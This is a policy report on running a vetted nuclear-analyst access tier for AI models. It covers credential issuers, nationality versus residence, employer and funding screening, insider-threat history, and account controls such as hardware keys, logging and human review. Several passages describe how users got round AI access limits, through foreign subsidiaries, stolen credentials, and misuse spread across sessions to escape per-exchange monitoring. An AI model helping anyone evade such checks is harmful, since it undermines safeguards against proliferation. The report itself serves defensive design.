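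Credentials are harder to revoke than to issue because a holder's job can end suddenly. A certificate of knowledge can reasonably last five years, but this credential should lapse after one year unless the agency renews it, and the company should check a list of cancelled credentials each time the user logs in. The agency would hear first about a resignation, while the company would see first if somebody was using the account to ask about evading inspections, so each must be able to stop access without waiting for the other. If the company suspends an account for misuse, it should tell the agency so that other companies can learn of it. It should not share the conversations unless they are needed for an investigation, since a body run by states should not know what analysts routinely ask about those states.

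If a credential holder turned out to be a spy, the company would probably have no claim against the IAEA, because INFCIRC/153 requires states to give the agency and its staff privileges and immunities for their work under inspection agreements. It is unclear whether vouching for an AI account would count as such work, but a prudent company would assume it couldn't recover any money. A company can sue a professional society more easily, but a society small enough to sell gold-level sponsorship for $1,000 a year couldn't pay for a serious mistake. A fair contract would make the issuer liable for skipping checks it had promised to do, and the companies would pay for its insurance. The company would remain responsible for its model's output.

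An American company would also remain responsible under US law. Where Part 810 applied to an answer, it would still need to know the user's nationality, no matter who had vouched for them. Except under the rule's allowance for IAEA staff, a credential that left out nationality would work only for answers the rule doesn't cover. The claim that credentials would let companies stop judging nationality is therefore only partly true, at least while the leading companies are American.

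### What each applicant would get

The Vienna inspector, who struggled under a company's standard rules, does best under this approach. The agency can confirm the inspector's post in minutes, and holding a Russian passport doesn't affect the credential. But the inspector still couldn't paste a state's declaration into the model, because the secrecy rule in INFCIRC/153 bars sharing it with an AI company, as with any other outside organisation. The agency would have to negotiate separately where its data goes.

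The IAEA's own channels are nearly useless to the Islamabad lecturer. The information portal is closed to the lecturer, who isn't a government official, and the other network may consult Pakistan's representatives before admitting anyone. The professional route is much better, because the lecturer could sit the WINS exam online and apply to join INMM on the strength of a relevant education, without any government's permission. Those credentials, along with two colleagues willing to vouch for the lecturer's research, should be enough for Desk Access. They might not justify Verification Access, because none of these bodies would know whether the university had a secret customer.

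A shared credential would help the Washington analyst least, mainly by saving the trouble of applying to several companies. An American company can already check a registered think tank in its own country, and an exam on protecting facilities would teach the analyst little about trade records.

### Who would run it

States govern the IAEA, and some would be tempted to have credentials denied to people who had embarrassed them. A government might ask the agency to reject an outside analyst who had written about its enrichment programme, and the practice of consulting an applicant's home country would give it a chance to do so. The simplest defence is for the IAEA to vouch only for its own staff. States would then have no more influence over access than they already have over hiring.

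That would leave NGO critics with no official sponsor. The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management could help, but its members come from industry and government as well as universities, and some might be reluctant to vouch for somebody who attacks their employer. Applicants should therefore be able to try a second issuer after a refusal. Impostors would also get a second try, so the second issuer should at least see the first one's reasons for refusing.

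Another objection comes from Pan and Cheng, who point out that the IAEA can't update its guidance as fast as AI advances and has no mandate to monitor models that people outside governments might misuse. At a panel that the VCDNP (2025) held with the Frontier Model Forum, with speakers from the IAEA and INTERPOL, participants stressed that nuclear security remains each state's responsibility. The IAEA would greatly expand its role if it vetted private researchers around the world. Confirming that somebody works in its Department of Safeguards is a much smaller task and doesn't require it to assess any model.

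Staffing seems to be less of an obstacle than mandate. Checking 400 analysts at five hours each would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. AI companies could easily afford that, and under Pan and Cheng's tax they might claim the cost as an offset. An issuer that depended on their money might hesitate to reject a customer they valued, so the companies should pay a fixed annual sum regardless of how many applicants are approved.

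Finding a willing issuer is the harder task. WINS tests knowledge and INMM admits members, but either would also have to check applicants' identities, ask why they want access, and set up procedures for revoking credentials and hearing appeals. Neither has publicly offered to do so. The IAEA could start with its own inspectors through an agreement with a single company, but analysts in think tanks and universities would have to wait for someone to build a system that covers them.

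## How to vet nationals of states of concern

The operator of a nuclear tier must decide how much citizenship of a state of concern should count against an applicant. Some people treat nationality as useful evidence of risk because a government that wants nuclear technology can order its citizens to supply it and threaten their relatives if they refuse. A reference letter would not reveal that pressure. Others think a nationality rule mainly shuts out people whose knowledge the field needs. An analyst who grew up in Iran can read an Iranian company register, may know which institutes answer to the military, and might spot a false address that a colleague in Washington would miss.

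These claims are compatible. Applicants from one country may be riskier on average than everyone else even though nearly all of them are honest.

### The analysts affected

Some of these analysts work in their own countries. Russia, China and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and also have specialists who study how to limit them, some in universities and some in institutes close to the government. Analysts in other countries need to work with them, because no agreement on Russian or Chinese weapons will last unless experts on both sides understand how inspectors could check compliance. Iranian specialists can explain a programme that outsiders see mostly through satellite images and inspection reports.

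Some nationals of states of concern live abroad as doctoral students, refugees, staff of international organisations or people who emigrated decades ago. A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor sued the Dutch government over a rule that kept Iranians out of nuclear subjects. According to Univers, a Dutch university newspaper, all three lived in the Netherlands and were Dutch citizens who could not renounce their Iranian citizenship.

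The field already favours some nationalities when it teaches people about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) invited nuclear specialists from any country to apply for a training programme, but stated a preference for candidates from the United States, its allies and partner countries. The institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) names the 26 people chosen from more than 100 applicants. They come from six countries, but all but a few work for American institutions. This preference is understandable in a programme that trains people who brief American generals. But a nuclear tier with the same preference would miss many of the people who understand the countries that analysts worry about most.

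### Citizenship, residence, employer and funding

Arguments about "Chinese researchers" or "Iranian users" often run together four different tests.

A citizenship test checks which passports someone holds. A company can do this in minutes, but the result is the same whether the person left the state of concern last week or at the age of two. A residence test checks where someone lives, which determines whose police could search their home and demand their password. An employer test checks who directs the work and receives the results, and can also cover the employer's owners. A funding test checks who pays for the work.

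A Russian citizen who lives in Vienna and works for the IAEA as a salaried inspector would fail only a citizenship test. An American at a think tank that depended on grants from a Chinese state company would pass the tests of citizenship, residence and employer, and fail only the funding test. If Pakistan counts as a state of concern, a Pakistani citizen who lives and lectures in Islamabad would fail at least two tests for what is really one reason.

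Regulators can assess a researcher's citizenship separately from their location, institution and funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) prohibits federal funding for life-sciences research in a country of concern, and for research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy does not make every citizen of a listed country an individual of concern. It also requires key researchers to disclose all non-federal support, which gives officials the information they need for a funding test.

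### What AI companies check now

The leading AI companies mostly test for residence and ownership. Anthropic's AI for Science Program, which gives researchers free use of the company's models, excludes legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and three occupied parts of Ukraine. Its rules, last updated in August 2026, have no citizenship test, although they exclude anyone whom US law or export controls bar from taking part. A Russian in Vienna could therefore apply, but an Austrian who had settled in Moscow could not. Pakistan isn't on the list, so the lecturer could apply too.

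Ordinary customers also face restrictions by country. RTÉ reported in September 2025 that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. Specialist models can launch in even fewer countries, as when OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind only in the United States.

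According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from restricted countries got round its location-based restrictions by using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore added an ownership test, which excludes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever it operates.

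Anthropic justifies this rule by arguing that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. This is a more persuasive reason than a general suspicion of foreigners. It applies well to an analyst's employer, and to an analyst living in China, whose account the police could demand to see. It is weaker for a Chinese citizen at a university in London, because the Chinese government might put pressure on that person's family but can't order a British university to hand over its files.

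The ownership test also misses foreign funding, which a nuclear tier would need to cover. Think tanks and universities usually have no shareholders, so a foreign government could pay for most of an institute's work without owning any of it. An AI company would therefore have to ask applicants about their funding, as the US government does with biologists. Applicants can lie about funding more easily than about a passport, but a false statement at least gives the company a clear reason to close the account later.

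### Britain's certificate for sensitive subjects

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) uses nationality to decide whom to check, and then assesses each person. Many foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can study a subject that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. According to the University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, citizens of certain countries are exempt based on nationality, not residence, and dual nationals are exempt if either of their nationalities is. Someone with an Iranian passport and an exempt one therefore avoids a check that a person with only an Iranian passport would face, although the Iranian government could put the same pressure on both.

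Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) reports that, according to the Foreign Office, officials turned down about 3% of applicants in 2024 and now receive nearly 40,000 applications a year. At that rate, they would refuse about 1,200 people a year and approve the rest, whereas a ban on the same nationalities would refuse everyone.

The scheme works less well for people whose cases take time. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), the minister Seema Malhotra said that the Foreign Office processed about 98% of applications within its standard of 30 working days. She put the previous year's total at about 35,000, so about 700 people waited longer. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for the University of St Andrews, described delays of up to six months. A group of leading universities had told her that some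 applicants gave up and went to other countries, and that companies had withdrawn from research projects because they couldn't wait.

Chamberlain also described a Syrian academic whose father died while officials were checking his application. If he had left Britain for the funeral, he would have had to restart the process. Students, universities and MPs had to use a single email address to ask about a case, and when Chamberlain's office rang the Foreign Office helpline, the person who answered didn't know what the scheme was. The Foreign Office sped up the check and finished it in about 14 days, but by then the academic had missed the funeral. A nuclear tier could avoid most of this cheaply by giving every applicant a named contact and a way to ask for an urgent decision.

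Outsiders can't tell whether officials treat some nationalities more harshly than others. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, when an MP asked how many Chinese applicants had succeeded or failed, the UK government cited national security and refused to release figures for any country. An AI company has no comparable reason for secrecy and could publish its refusals by nationality each year, leaving out countries with only a few applicants.

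Some critics think the scheme is too lax. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, found hundreds of scientists at UK universities who had ties to military-linked Chinese universities and were researching subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction. It said the United States would have barred them from almost all postgraduate study. The Society accused none of them of wrongdoing, so its count shows how many people a stricter rule would exclude, but not how many of them would have misused what they learned. Its complaint was also about institutional ties, which a nationality test would screen for poorly. Such a test would refuse Chinese researchers with no link to the military and admit a European who had spent three years in a laboratory at one of the military-linked universities.

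### The Dutch ban on Iranians

The Netherlands tried something closer to a ban, and its courts struck it down. Slegers, in *How to keep out foreign researchers*, traces the policy to early 2007, when Dutch officials feared that Iran would get nuclear knowledge through Dutch universities. A Dutch official told the US embassy that the government could easily refuse a visa to an Iranian who wanted to study nuclear physics, but that judges were more likely to overturn a refusal for higher mathematics or chemistry. The intelligence services also lacked the staff to monitor students after they arrived. Ministers wrote to universities asking for great restraint in admitting Iranians, and two technical universities responded by barring them months before any regulation existed.

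A 2008 Dutch regulation kept Iranian citizens out of several nuclear sites and required them to get clearance before studying sensitive subjects. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2010 that this was discrimination. According to DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010), Dutch television reported that no other country had such a ban.

The government appealed but also softened the rule. *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2010), published in the country's official gazette, dropped the ban on visiting sites and said that officials would refuse only individuals who posed an unacceptable risk. The government accepted that Iran was not obviously likely to benefit from the knowledge of dual nationals such as refugees. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, Zijlstra (2012) told parliament that the government had refused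 only three exemptions under the revised rule by February 2012.

An appeal court found that the Dutch ban on Iranian students had hindered the careers of the three people who sued, rejecting a minister's argument that it had not kept any Iranian student from studying. The Supreme Court upheld their case in December 2012. DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012) reports that the court saw no need to single out Iranians to comply with United Nations sanctions, since other countries had complied without doing so. Under the ruling, the government could still keep sensitive knowledge from Iran, as long as its method did not depend on a student's nationality.

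The Dutch government's solution, set out in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013), was to require students and researchers of every nationality, including Dutch, to get an exemption for a short list of subjects, all at Delft University of Technology. The government suspended the policy under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and revived it when UN sanctions returned last year. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026) again applies to all nationalities. Officials check whether applicants have a personal, academic or professional network in Iran, and ask them to cover their passport photographs.

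Checking everyone led to few refusals. Ad Valvas' *Knowledge embargo* reports on a similar Dutch system that began in 2019 and covered knowledge useful to Iran, North Korea and Russia. In five years, officials handled more than 2,000 requests, refused two outright and flagged an elevated risk in 13 others. Those 15 cases made up about 0.75% of requests.

The small number of refusals understates the damage, because it doesn't include applicants whom nobody hired. Slegers reports that in 2019 Iranian researchers waited more than nine months for a decision, and that several research groups stopped hiring Iranians because they couldn't leave a job empty for so long. The rule was formally neutral, but the delays fell hardest on people with Iranian connections, and employers reacted by discriminating.

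Accounts differ on how urgent the problem was. Bonger and Belleman, writing for Delft's university newspaper, say the government tightened its checks because it suspected an Iranian student there of gathering knowledge about rockets. Slegers quotes the foreign minister as saying the intelligence services had given no reason for concern at that moment. Suspicion of one student might justify careful checks on a few research groups, but it hardly justifies leaving everyone else without a response for nine months.

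Tests based on employers can also become nationality tests. In 2020 the ministry warned Dutch universities against working with nine sanctioned Iranian institutions, including the internationally respected Sharif University. The University of Twente then barred its staff from hiring anyone who had ever studied at any of them. Most people who study in Iran are Iranian, so the rule in effect excluded many Iranian scientists because of where they had chosen to study at eighteen. After criticism, the university adopted a much better test in 2021, limiting the rule to people with active ties or military research.

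The Dutch government wants to extend screening to more countries and subjects, but hasn't found a workable way to do it. In June, it told parliament that it could not legally limit screening to people from outside Europe, and that its draft law for screening everyone in sensitive fields was not feasible (*Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid*, 2026). The draft was too vague about which research needed protection, so it could have led to far more checks than necessary, and experts who could define that research more precisely were scarce. Ad Valvas put the expected number of checks at 8,000 a year. The government is now studying a narrower version.

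A ruling against the Dutch state doesn't bind a US company, and courts in other countries may view nationality rules differently. A nuclear tier would also be far smaller than the Dutch plan, so a company could ask every applicant the same questions.

### American bans

The U.S. Code's *Exclusion of citizens of Iran seeking education*, passed in 2012, requires the government to refuse a visa to any Iranian citizen who the Secretary of State finds is coming to study for a career in Iran's energy sector, or in nuclear science or engineering there. Because the exclusion depends on purpose as well as nationality, it does not cover an Iranian who wants to study physics and then teach in Ohio. According to National Law Review, it may cover someone studying business or computer science who intends to use those skills in Iran's oil, gas or nuclear industry.

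Some universities applied a much cruder rule than the law required. In 2015 the University of Massachusetts stopped admitting Iranians to certain science and engineering programmes, saying it was only complying with the law. The State Department replied that the law did not keep out qualified Iranians, according to Time's *UMass Bars Iranian Students from Science Programs*. *U.S. university reverses ban on Iranian science students* reports that the university dropped the ban after protests. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes Virginia Commonwealth University telling Iranians it could not admit them to graduate study in mechanical or nuclear engineering. The article also says that Coursera, an online course provider, had blocked users in Iran and Syria the year before, then restored access to most of its courses.

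An AI company's lawyers will also prefer to exclude more people than the law requires, because admitting an honest Iranian analyst earns the company only a subscription fee, while admitting a dishonest one could bring a criminal investigation. The June 2026 directive, which required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, will have made those lawyers more cautious. If a government wants companies to judge people individually, it should state in writing which nationals they may serve and protect companies that follow its instructions.

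US law restricts access by nationality to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Since 2001, it has barred citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism from handling these agents, unless they are permanent US residents. Other people who want access, including Americans, have to pass an FBI check. When Congress wrote the rule, the list included Iran and North Korea but not Russia, China or Pakistan. A nuclear tier could not simply use that list, because a country's record on terrorism is a poor guide to whether it buys nuclear equipment through front companies. The exception for permanent residents is worth copying, because someone's ties can change while their citizenship stays the same.

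### Counting the mistakes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 people apply to a nuclear tier over several years and 10 of them are dishonest. Individual screening catches 8 of the 10 but wrongly refuses 5% of the 4,990 honest applicants, or about 250 people. Suppose the company instead bans applicants from certain countries and admits everyone else. If the ban covers 400 applicants, 4 of them dishonest, the company refuses 396 honest analysts and admits 6 of the 10 dishonest applicants.

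Screening does better on both counts, even though nationality does help predict dishonesty in this example. One in 100 applicants from the banned countries is dishonest, nearly eight times the rate among other applicants (about one in 770). But a ban excludes the 99% who are honest and misses most of the dishonest applicants, who come from other countries.

The result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

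| Assumption | Screening: dishonest caught | Screening: honest refused | Ban: dishonest caught | Ban: honest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 250 | 4 | 396 |
| Poor screening, which catches 3 and wrongly refuses 10% | 3 | 499 | 4 | 396 |
| 9 of the 10 dishonest applicants come from the banned countries | 8 | 250 | 9 | 391 |
| The ban covers only 50 applicants, 4 of them dishonest | 8 | 250 | 4 | 46 |

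With the other numbers unchanged, the ban does better than screening on both counts only if screening catches fewer than 4 of the 10 dishonest applicants and refuses more than about 8% of honest ones. When nearly all the dishonest applicants come from the banned countries, the ban catches one more of them than screening does, but refuses 141 more honest people. A ban on a very small group turns away few honest analysts, but it also misses most of the dishonest applicants. It might suit North Korea, where an independent analyst could hardly have an account anyway.

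Real refusal rates suggest that 5% is pessimistic. A nuclear tier that refused applicants at the Dutch rate would turn away fewer than 40 of the 5,000, and at the British rate about 150, including those it was right to refuse. Catching 8 out of 10 dishonest applicants may be optimistic, because nobody outside the two governments can say how many their checks missed, and both governments can consult intelligence files that an AI company doesn't have.

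A company could screen everybody and also refuse everyone from the banned countries. If screening works equally well for all nationalities, adding the ban catches 0.8 more dishonest people on average and refuses 376 more honest ones, or 470 for each additional dishonest person caught. The best argument for a ban is that screening may work less well for applicants from these countries, because a government can provide its agent with a real university post, real publications and a supervisor who answers the phone. If screening therefore caught only 1 of the 4 dishonest applicants from these countries, adding the ban would catch the other 3 and refuse about 125 honest analysts for each one caught.

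Whether keeping out an impostor justifies losing these analysts' work depends on what the tier unlocks. An impostor in a tier that never gives out weapon designs or production methods might learn which purchasing patterns look suspicious. That would do real harm, but it's hard to believe that preventing it is worth losing 125 analysts' work, let alone 470. The answer could differ for Assessment Access, the highest level in the illustrative tier, where a dishonest user could study weaknesses at a real nuclear site.

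Checking the same 400 people more closely would turn away far fewer honest applicants than a ban. Suppose a second check catches half of the dishonest applicants whom the first one missed and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. It would refuse about 47 honest people for each dishonest one caught if the first check works well, and about 13 if it works badly. In both cases, the company could make some use of the evidence in a passport while refusing about a tenth as many honest people per dishonest one caught as it would under a ban.

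These sums also depend on dishonest people not reacting to the rule. If the company publishes a list of banned countries, a smuggling network can recruit someone from a country that isn't on it, just as firms from restricted countries used Anthropic's services through foreign subsidiaries. The ban would then keep out all 396 honest applicants but fewer than 4 dishonest ones.

### Alternatives to a nationality ban

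The simplest remedy is to reserve extra checks for more sensitive levels of access. Desk Access, the level for people who work from public sources, could be open to citizens of any country who prove their identity, subject to export law, because it gives an impostor little to steal. Extra checks would begin with Verification Access, which covers how inspectors detect cheating. This works only if the company keeps the list of restricted tasks short. The Dutch list had six entries in 2013, and the 2026 version includes "advanced physics" and "advanced computer simulation", which describe a large share of modern science. The Dutch government also worried that publishing which university departments needed screening would reveal sensitive information. Similarly, a company that published exactly which questions it restricts would help people who wanted to avoid attention, so it could publish the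 general categories and give approved users the details.

Individual review is the fairest way to decide who gets Verification Access, provided the reviewer asks everyone about the same things. These should include current employers, current funders, and any duty to report to a government or military body. A Russian who left the country years ago and has no such ties would pass, while an American paid by a Russian state company would have to explain the payments. Applicants from states of concern could expect a second check, since the figures above suggest it is worthwhile. But the company shouldn't refuse anyone for their nationality alone, and it should set a deadline for the second check. Otherwise employers will learn to avoid these applicants, as Dutch research groups did.

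An American company would still have to record applicants' citizenship because of Part 810, but it should keep that legal question separate from its judgement of their honesty. If it refuses an applicant, it should say whether the reason was Part 810 or doubts about their honesty.

Institutional sponsors can help a company assess applicants who are hard to vet from abroad. A university can confirm whether someone works there, what they teach and whether colleagues have seen the research. It may know less about their past. A study for the Dutch government found that universities checked identity documents at several stages of admission but paid less attention to CVs and references. Sponsors can also be overcautious, like the University of Massachusetts, or too loyal to their own students. A company should therefore make the decision itself and ask sponsors to confirm specific facts. It should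 give little weight to a sponsor controlled by a state of concern, since officials could tell it what to write.

The Islamabad lecturer is harder to vet than the Vienna inspector. The IAEA can confirm the inspector's post, but a reviewer in California can't easily tell whether the lecturer's university is honest. Two referees from outside Pakistan who know the lecturer's work would be better evidence than the university's word. A company could start the lecturer with Desk Access and consider Verification Access after a year.

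Residence in a state of concern is the most defensible reason to refuse someone outright. The company can't protect an analyst in Moscow or Tehran from a police officer who wants to see the account, and the analyst might be safer without an account. But refusal excludes people who can visit a firm's registered address or ask a former colleague what a laboratory makes. A partner institute abroad could partly make up for this by using the model itself and sending the analyst finished work drawn from public sources, after checking that sanctions and export rules allow it. The arrangement would be slow and rather unequal, but the analyst could correct mistakes about their own country before publication.

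## Abuse by approved users and theft of their accounts

Even careful screening admits some dishonest applicants, and it can't predict how an honest one will behave later. The operator of a nuclear tier would have to plan for an applicant who lied to get in, an honest analyst who is later bribed or threatened, a colleague who borrows an approved user's account, and a stranger who steals one. The first two are approved insiders, meaning people who passed vetting and then misused their access. The last two were never vetted, so stricter vetting wouldn't stop them.

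### What each would gain

The damage that an abusive user or account thief could do depends on what the tier adds to the public chatbots, open-weight models and libraries they can already use. The illustrative tier described earlier would never help anyone design a weapon or produce material for one.

Someone who lies to get approved stands to learn the most from the model because they start with the least inside knowledge. With Desk Access, the level for people who work from public sources, a smuggler might learn which combinations of purchases look suspicious, though experienced smugglers have probably worked out much of this from their own failed orders. Verification Access is more worrying because it covers how inspectors detect cheating, which a state planning to cheat would want to know.

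A bribed IAEA inspector could reveal how inspectors work without using the model. The account would let the inspector answer faster and on subjects outside their specialty, but most of the damage would come from what they already knew. The same access would add much more to what a bribed think-tank analyst could reveal if the analyst had never seen an inspection. A company could therefore limit the harm by unlocking little beyond what a user's job already exposes them to. For Verification Access, that favours inspectorates over everyone else.

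Most colleagues who borrow an account are honest and trying to meet a deadline, and they might learn nothing the account's owner wouldn't have told them. But the company's records would show the wrong person as the user, and if the borrower were a foreign national, lending the account, even as an innocent favour, might count as a deemed export under Part 810.

Someone who steals an approved user's account can get answers from the model and may also be able to read the user's saved conversations. The Vienna inspector's conversations would show which facility the inspector doubted and why. A thief could not get that information from any model, so the user's own work may be the most valuable thing in the account.

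### Khan, Iraq and Iran

A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, is the best-known insider in the history of proliferation. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for FDO, a Dutch contractor to URENCO, the joint British, Dutch and German venture that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, shows how easily he gained access. According to one page of the file, he was allowed to see only documents marked "restricted" and was put on secret ones because of a misunderstanding. According to another, he was cleared for secret material, but a security officer had failed to tell the commission that had to approve anyone from outside the three countries. Either way, Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He took documents home, where his wife helped to translate them, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings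 for him.

Khan may not have lied to get the job. The file contains no sign that he arrived intending to steal, and no grounds for suspicion before 1974. India tested a nuclear device that year. *Part 1* suggests that the test may have changed his mind, and criticises the Dutch for having no continuing review that might have noticed. He was removed from the centrifuge project in 1975 because of security concerns. From Pakistan he kept asking URENCO's staff and contractors for information, and he could still travel to the Netherlands, because the gravity of what he had done did not become clear until 1979. According to Hansard (1980), the record of the British parliament, an MP asked the prime minister why the Dutch had taken four years to tell their partners. She replied that a confidential Dutch report had examined how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities.

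The file gives only the British view, and other archives may change this account. But it records a mistake that an AI company could easily repeat. People assumed that anyone with a security clearance could be trusted to handle technology useful to a weapons programme. The clearance process existed to protect secrets, however, and officials may not yet have seen Pakistan as a proliferation risk. An AI company would be making the same assumption if it accepted a government clearance as sufficient for nuclear access.

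Iraq benefited from people whose access was legitimate. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, quotes a draft report by Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, on how a network of students obtained information from US laboratories. Much of it was unclassified but hard to get in poorer countries, and Hamza thought that people who could do some of their research at American universities and laboratories had access to the best sources. This is one participant's account, and much of what was scarce then is now online. Still, an approved user who passed ordinary answers to a government would be at least as hard to recognise as a student photocopying reports.

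In May 2025 the IAEA told its member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The documents included questions that inspectors intended to ask on future visits, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the incident had happened several years earlier. Tehran called the accusation slanderous and unsubstantiated, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*.

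It is unclear whether Iran had help from a disloyal employee, broke into a computer or got the documents some other way, so the case can't show which control would have kept them safe. If the agency is right, though, a state under inspection will try to obtain inspectors' questions as well as their findings.

### What background checks miss

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. One of its ten lessons is not to assume that background checks will solve the insider problem. The checks often miss things, as when Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. People also change after they join. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee, had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

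Coercion is harder to screen for, because a check may find nothing wrong with the person who is later coerced. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland after kidnapping the families of two managers. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no check or monitoring system can prevent people from acting to protect their families. A nuclear tier could at least let users freeze their own accounts immediately, without giving a reason, so that an analyst under threat would have less access to hand over.

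The guide covers only failures, so it can't show how many spies background checks have kept out. Its cases are a good reason to add other controls, but not to drop the checks.

Private companies also have fewer records to check than governments do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for how AI laboratories could protect their most valuable models from the most capable spy agencies. Under the draft, staff would fill in a private version of the US government's security-clearance form, and laboratories would interview employees and their referees for the most sensitive jobs. The draft describes this as the closest the private sector can get to a government clearance, but calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether governments would have to help.

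The SL5 standard covers a laboratory's own employees and protects models far more dangerous than anything a nuclear tier would unlock, so analysts don't need such thorough vetting. But a company that can't fully vet engineers who come to its office every day should not expect to do better with a stranger in another country. Companies also make simple errors in verification. OpenAI removed some individuals from its cybersecurity programme after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to apply again.

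Colleagues may know more about an approved user than any vetting body does. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems. It found that 97% had already worried a supervisor or coworker, but the organisations had ignored the signs. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant, and everyone can hope that somebody else will do it. Before an army officer killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, two counterterrorism teams each thought the other was monitoring his emails to a foreign extremist.

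A think tank will not report an employee who misuses an account if all its other employees could lose theirs as a result. A company running a nuclear tier should therefore suspend only the individual, unless the institution took part in the abuse. The company should also decide in advance who follows up on a warning.

### Controls on accounts

User caps reduce the number of accounts that somebody could steal, borrow or buy. At the two higher levels of its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic allows organisations to add only members of the team named in the application. On its developer platform, every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access until its numbers are back within the limit. Counting administrators is sensible, because people who protect a system can also abuse it. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of the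 insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

There is no direct evidence that caps prevent misuse, but having fewer accounts should lower an organisation's risk of theft. If each account had a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), an organisation with 25 accounts would have a 12% chance of losing at least one. With 75 accounts the chance would be 31%, and with 300 it would be 78%. Splitting the 300 accounts among four organisations would not change the total risk. A cap also doesn't stop misuse by someone who lied to become one of the 25 users, and a very low cap could encourage staff who can't get an account to borrow a colleague's.

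Hardware keys are the best defence against account theft. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that an identity check connects a real person to an account, and the key then protects that account at each login. The key is a small device that holds a credential its owner can't copy to a phone or a password manager, so someone who tricks a user into revealing a password still can't log in. OpenAI gave existing individual members of its cybersecurity programme until October 1 to register a key, a month later than the date first reported. Members who turn the protection off can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. Those who lose their keys but have saved a recovery code must wait 48 hours, and those who have neither keys nor a code may lose the account permanently.

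These keys guard against account theft, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. OpenAI's guidance doesn't give figures for thefts before and after its rule, so the case for the keys rests on how they work. They may discourage casual borrowing of accounts, but they can't stop a liar or a bribed analyst, because each logs in with their own key. OpenAI's rule covers individuals, while organisations follow a separate process. A nuclear tier should require everyone to use keys, because the accounts most worth stealing would belong to organisations such as the IAEA.

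Logging could help in all four cases if somebody examines the logs. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that judges each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. This is plausible for nuclear work. It would be normal for the Vienna inspector to ask one question about how inspectors choose what to sample, but forty such questions about one country in a weekend, from an account that usually summarises journal articles, would justify a phone call. A well-informed liar is harder to catch this way, because the account would have no period of honest use for comparison.

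Human review of flagged conversations is practical when the access tier is small. If 400 analysts each sent 50 sensitive requests a week and the system flagged 1% of them, one specialist could read the 200 flagged conversations in about 33 hours a week, at ten minutes each. But analysts' questions resemble weapons work, so the rate might be 5%, which would require four or five specialists. Nearly all the flags would be false, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms stop checking carefully.

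Bunn and Sagan describe how frequent false alarms can make guards slow to respond to a real intrusion. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and no guard checked until the protesters had been hammering on the building for some time. A company could test whether its reviewers stay alert by planting a few fake suspicious conversations among the real ones. The tests should be unannounced, because Y-12's guards had earlier scored "outstanding" in exercises whose details their managers had leaked to them.

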